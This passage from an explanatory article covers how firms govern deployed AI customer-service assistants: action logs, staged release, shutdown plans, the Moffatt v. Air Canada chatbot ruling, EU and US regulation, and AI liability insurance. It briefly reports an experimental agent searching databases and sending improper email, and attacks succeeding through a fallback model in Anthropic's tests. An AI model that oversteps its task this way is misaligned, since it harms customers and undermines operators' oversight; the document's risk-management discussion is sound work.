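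Logs of what the agent tried to do can give earlier warning than its finished work. In Voroshilov's experiment, the agent's database searches revealed the problem even in runs where it sent no improper email. For high-risk uses, Hong Kong's securities regulator expects a person to review a model's output before it reaches the user. Voroshilov points out that this check can't detect a well-written email to the wrong person. A firm can also use the logs to show a regulator what its agent did, including the times it refused.

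Staged release limits the damage from failures that the tests missed. If the insurer gives a new version 1% of its traffic for two weeks, that version handles about 384 conversations. Suppose it fails once in 100 conversations, a hundred times as often as the old version. The insurer would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would see about four, compared with 384 if it had released the new version to everyone. If the new version failed only twice as often as the old one, the insurer would very likely see no failures in two weeks, so it still needs to run the larger tests.

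The insurer also has to be able to stop the assistant at any hour. It should decide in advance what triggers a stop, who may order one and what customers get instead. Switching to an older model can be risky, because in some of Anthropic's attack tests the successful attacks came through the older model that took over flagged requests. Showing customers a fixed message and having them wait for a member of staff is slower but more predictable.

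### Who bears the consequences

A failure that reaches a customer can lead to a legal claim against the operator, as in the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on a page the chatbot linked to, this was not allowed, and Air Canada refused the refund.

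Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

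The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision in British Columbia, which courts elsewhere don't have to follow, and the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The airline lost for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. An operator with records of its tests and corrections would at least have some evidence that it had taken care. The award was small, but an operator whose assistant gave the same wrong answer to 2,000 customers could owe C$1.3 million.

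Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) will require high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article does not specify an appropriate failure rate, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal difficulties in it.

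Nobody has to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For most systems already in use by then, the rules will apply only after a significant change in design. Annex III includes pricing life and health insurance, but probably not an assistant that answers questions and pays small refunds. Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them in use, and the Commission must issue a template for it by September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

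If an American bank ran a similar assistant, the main federal guidance on model risk would cover neither the assistant nor the payment service. Regulators replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the agency that supervises national banks, explains that the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. It also leaves out ordinary rule-based software, such as the payment service. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is expected to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

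The exclusion doesn't free banks from managing the risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that regulators' general expectations still apply to these tools. Banks also face more specific demands from examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC's separate framework for examiners (2026) covers customer service among other uses, and has sections on testing, monitoring and human control.

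Insurance can cover part of the loss, but a standard policy may not. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies and a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI from 2021 to 2025. The rise started from a low base, because few businesses used the technology in 2021. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An operator therefore has to check whether its own policy covers generative AI.

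Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. In May 2025 the Financial Times described policies from the start-up Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. Such a policy could help after a bad update, but it wouldn't pay for the hundred failures a year that the insurer already expects. An operator could claim only if it had measured how well the system worked at the start.
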